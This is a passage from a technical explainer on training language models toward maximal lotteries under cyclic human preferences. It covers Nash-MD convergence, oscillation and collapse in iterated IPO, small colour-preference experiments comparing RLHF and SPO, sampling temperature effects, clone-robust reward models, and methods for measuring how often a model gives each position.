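Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy does so. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The table shows the solutions for the three-group profile when the reference model gives each response a third of the time.

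| Penalty τ | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| None | 50% | 20% | 30% |

At τ = 0.1 the policy gives b more often than c, whereas the maximal lottery gives c more often. So a developer could solve the penalised game exactly and still get a policy noticeably different from the intended maximal lottery.

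The penalty also lets the latest policy converge, not just the average. Munos and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, it forms an opponent by moving the current policy a little towards the reference model, so that the opponent's probability of giving response y is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ). It then applies the same update rule as before, starting from this opponent and using win rates against it. The repeated pull towards the reference makes the policy spiral inward instead of circling.

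With a suitable step-size schedule, the KL divergence of the policy from the penalised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. Training may converge much faster, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalised equilibrium approaches the maximal lottery.

Munos and colleagues tested approximate versions on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A Nash-MD model trained against an opponent with a one-eighth weight on the reference beat an RLHF model 60% of the time. A model trained by pure self-play beat the same RLHF model 49% of the time, and one trained only against the fixed reference beat it 15% of the time. They warn that the results aren't a fair comparison of NLHF and RLHF, since the two relied on different learned models of preference. We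 also can't tell from win rates whether a model learned the right mixture, because a policy that always gives one good summary could score just as well against these opponents.

Another approach tries to stop the circling without a penalty, by correcting each update for how the win rates have just changed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study this method in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They prove that after an initial phase the latest policy approaches an equilibrium at a geometric rate, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The three-group profile meets this condition if a, b and c are the only responses, but not if the model can also write gibberish, because no maximal lottery picks a response that loses to all the others.

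### Training in repeated rounds

Developers often collect comparisons of the current model's responses, train on them and start again with the new model. Some also reset the reference model to the latest version. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this loop for identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that trains directly on comparisons. (The two papers have different lead authors named Chen.) One round of IPO gives

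π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β · P(y ≻ μ))

where μ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. Two settings link the rounds. The first, α, runs from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that is always the latest model. The second, λ, is the share of comparison responses that come from the latest model. When both equal 1, the loop is the same as the self-play update.

Take a cycle of three responses in which every majority is 1/2 + m. Starting near the even mixture, the policy oscillates and never settles if

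α² + (mβλ)²/3 > 1

With 60–40 majorities (m = 0.1) and all comparisons drawn from the latest model, training with a fixed reference oscillates when β exceeds about 17.3. At α = 0.9 the threshold is about 7.5, and at α = 1 training oscillates for any positive β. A second theorem guarantees convergence from every starting point, but in this example it applies only when β is below about 11.5 with a fixed reference, or 1.2 at α = 0.9. Mixing in responses from an older model lowers λ, which makes oscillation less likely.

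When preferences are consistent, repeated rounds can instead make the policy collapse onto one response. In the two-group split with β = 1 and a reference that gives A and B equally often, one round of IPO produces a policy that gives A 52.5% of the time. Further rounds leave it there as long as the reference stays fixed. If the developer resets the reference after each round, the odds of A grow by the same factor each round, even though the penalty stays equally strong. A reaches 73% after ten rounds and over 99% after fifty. Chen and colleagues prove that the top response eventually takes all the probability for a broad class of consistent preferences, including any Bradley–Terry preferences without ties. They report similar oscillation and collapse for DPO.

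In their main experiments, they applied the formula to preferences among four responses, built from the ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, which produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly consistent ones. Oscillation in the cyclic cases and concentration in the consistent ones both grew with α and with the product of β and λ. These experiments iterated an equation and didn't train a language model. Choosing the quality at random can create cycles by itself, so we can't infer from the 118 cases how often people's preferences are cyclic.

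### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a language model towards a maximal lottery. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for its favourite colour and generated preferences for three imaginary populations choosing among red (R), green (G) and blue (B). The first population is the five-person example in which Borda scores overrule a majority. They trained one copy of the model on a fitted reward, as in RLHF, and another with SPO.

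| Rankings in the population | RLHF model | SPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Two people R, G, B; three people B, R, G | Almost always R | Almost always B |
| Two people R, B; three people B, R | Almost always B | Almost always B |
| One person each R, G, B; G, B, R; B, R, G | Always one colour (G in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows differ only in whether green is available. Adding green switched the RLHF model from blue to red, while the SPO model kept choosing blue. In the third row the majorities form a cycle, and the SPO model matched the maximal lottery, which gives each colour equal probability.

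These results confirm the theory in a very small setting. Each experiment used 2,048 synthetic comparisons and one fixed prompt, and each answer was a single colour word. The SPO model's preference function looked up the shares in the dataset, so it did not have to generalise to unfamiliar responses as a learned preference model would.

The cyclic case is also a weaker test than it looks. For the SPO model, the researchers increased a bonus for varied output and made 10% of each training batch an even sample of the three colours. Both measures push the model towards an even split, which was also the correct answer. They didn't prevent it from settling on one colour in the first experiment, but a cycle with a target such as 50%, 20% and 30% would test much better whether the model had learned the lottery or was just spreading its output.

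### Collapse and sampling temperature

In full-size models, the usual worry is that the output becomes too uniform. Halpern and colleagues cite studies in which training on preferences reduced the diversity of responses and amplified majority views, but they don't say how much diversity was lost. Part of the cause is the preference collapse described earlier, which gets worse with stronger optimisation.

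A fall in diversity doesn't by itself show that a model has dropped anyone's point of view, though. A model that stops making spelling mistakes also produces less varied text. Conversely, a model could word the religious reply in many ways and never give the secular one.

The mixture can also change after training. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a, b and c are single-token answers and the model has learned the maximal lottery exactly.

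| Temperature | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With longer responses, lowering the temperature can even favour the minority's view. Suppose the model gives the religious reply 60% of the time, with six equally likely opening words (10% each), and the secular reply 40% of the time, always with the same opening word. Near temperature 0, the model almost always picks the most likely first word, so it almost always gives the secular reply. At a temperature of 0.5, the secular reply still appears 73% of the time. A developer who wants to keep a particular mixture therefore has to check it at the temperature users will get.

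### Near-copies

Differences in wording affect training too. As noted earlier, adding one extra copy of a moves a ahead of b in the three-group profile's Borda scores, and so in a standard reward model.

Ariel Procaccia and coauthors, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, require a reward model to be robust to approximate clones. When someone adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly equal rewards, and the other responses' rewards should barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet this requirement.

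Their remedy represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight w(y) of a response y is the share of that space that is closer to y than to any other candidate, so near-copies divide a region between them. The new loss multiplies the term for each pair y and z by w(y) · w(z) and adds a small penalty on large rewards. If b and c each have a third of the space and the two copies share the remaining third, b again ranks above a, with a weighted Borda score of 0.533 against 0.517.

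The weights now affect the result as the sampling shares did before, so a would beat b again if c occupied less than 30% of the space. The proof also assumes that preference probabilities change gradually with distance. This can fail if the map is based on wording, because adding "not" can reverse a piece of medical advice, and the map would still place the two versions close together.

In a maximal lottery, a slightly more popular rewording of response *a* receives all of *a*'s probability, but a KL penalty makes this shift smaller. If 51% of people prefer the rewording, the penalty's weight τ is 0.1, and the reference model gives both versions equal probability, the two versions split that probability about 51 to 49.

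However, the penalty makes the total depend on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives every string equal probability. Adding the rewording then raises the share it gives to the two versions of a from a third to a half. At τ = 0.1, the trained policy's total for a rises from 44% to 54%, although nobody's opinion of a, b or c has changed. If the two versions had instead split a's original third, the total would have stayed almost the same.

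### From strings to positions

People who want a mixed policy usually care about positions, such as how often a grieving user gets a secular reply, and not about particular strings. The probability of a position is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

π(position) = Σ π(y), over every response y that takes the position

In the colour experiments each position was a single word, so a guarantee about strings was also a guarantee about positions. In ordinary text, one position may have millions of wordings, most of which the model will never produce, so a guarantee about strings may be of little use for predicting how often a position appears. For example, suppose a rule guarantees each string a probability of at least a tenth of the share of people who rank it first. If everyone in a minority has a different favourite wording, the guarantee applies to each wording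 separately, and finding how often the minority's position appears requires adding up the probabilities of its wordings.

Researchers could measure the mixture by sampling many responses to the same prompt at the deployment temperature and asking several people to classify each one without knowing which model wrote it. The categories would need to include refusals and blends. Without a category for blends, a model that always mentions both faith and time might look the same as one that alternates between them. Estimating a 40% share to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 independent samples, while estimating it to within 5 points takes about 370. An AI classifier could classify most of the responses if it agreed closely with people on a subset.

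They should repeat the measurement on successive versions of the model. If the share of secular replies rises and falls between versions, the average over training may match the target even though no single version does. They should also reword the prompt. A model might always give the religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" and always give the secular one to "I lost someone and I'm finding it hard". Its pooled answers to both prompts could look like a 50–50 lottery even though each user's wording determined the reply.

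If the target is based on majority margins, researchers also need to test whether any response beats the lottery, because matching a set of shares doesn't show that none does. They could collect strong rival responses from other models and people, then have new annotators compare each rival with random draws from the trained policy. If annotators preferred any rival clearly more than half the time, the policy would not be a maximal lottery for that population. Finding no such rival would be weaker evidence that the policy is one, since nobody can test every response a model might give.
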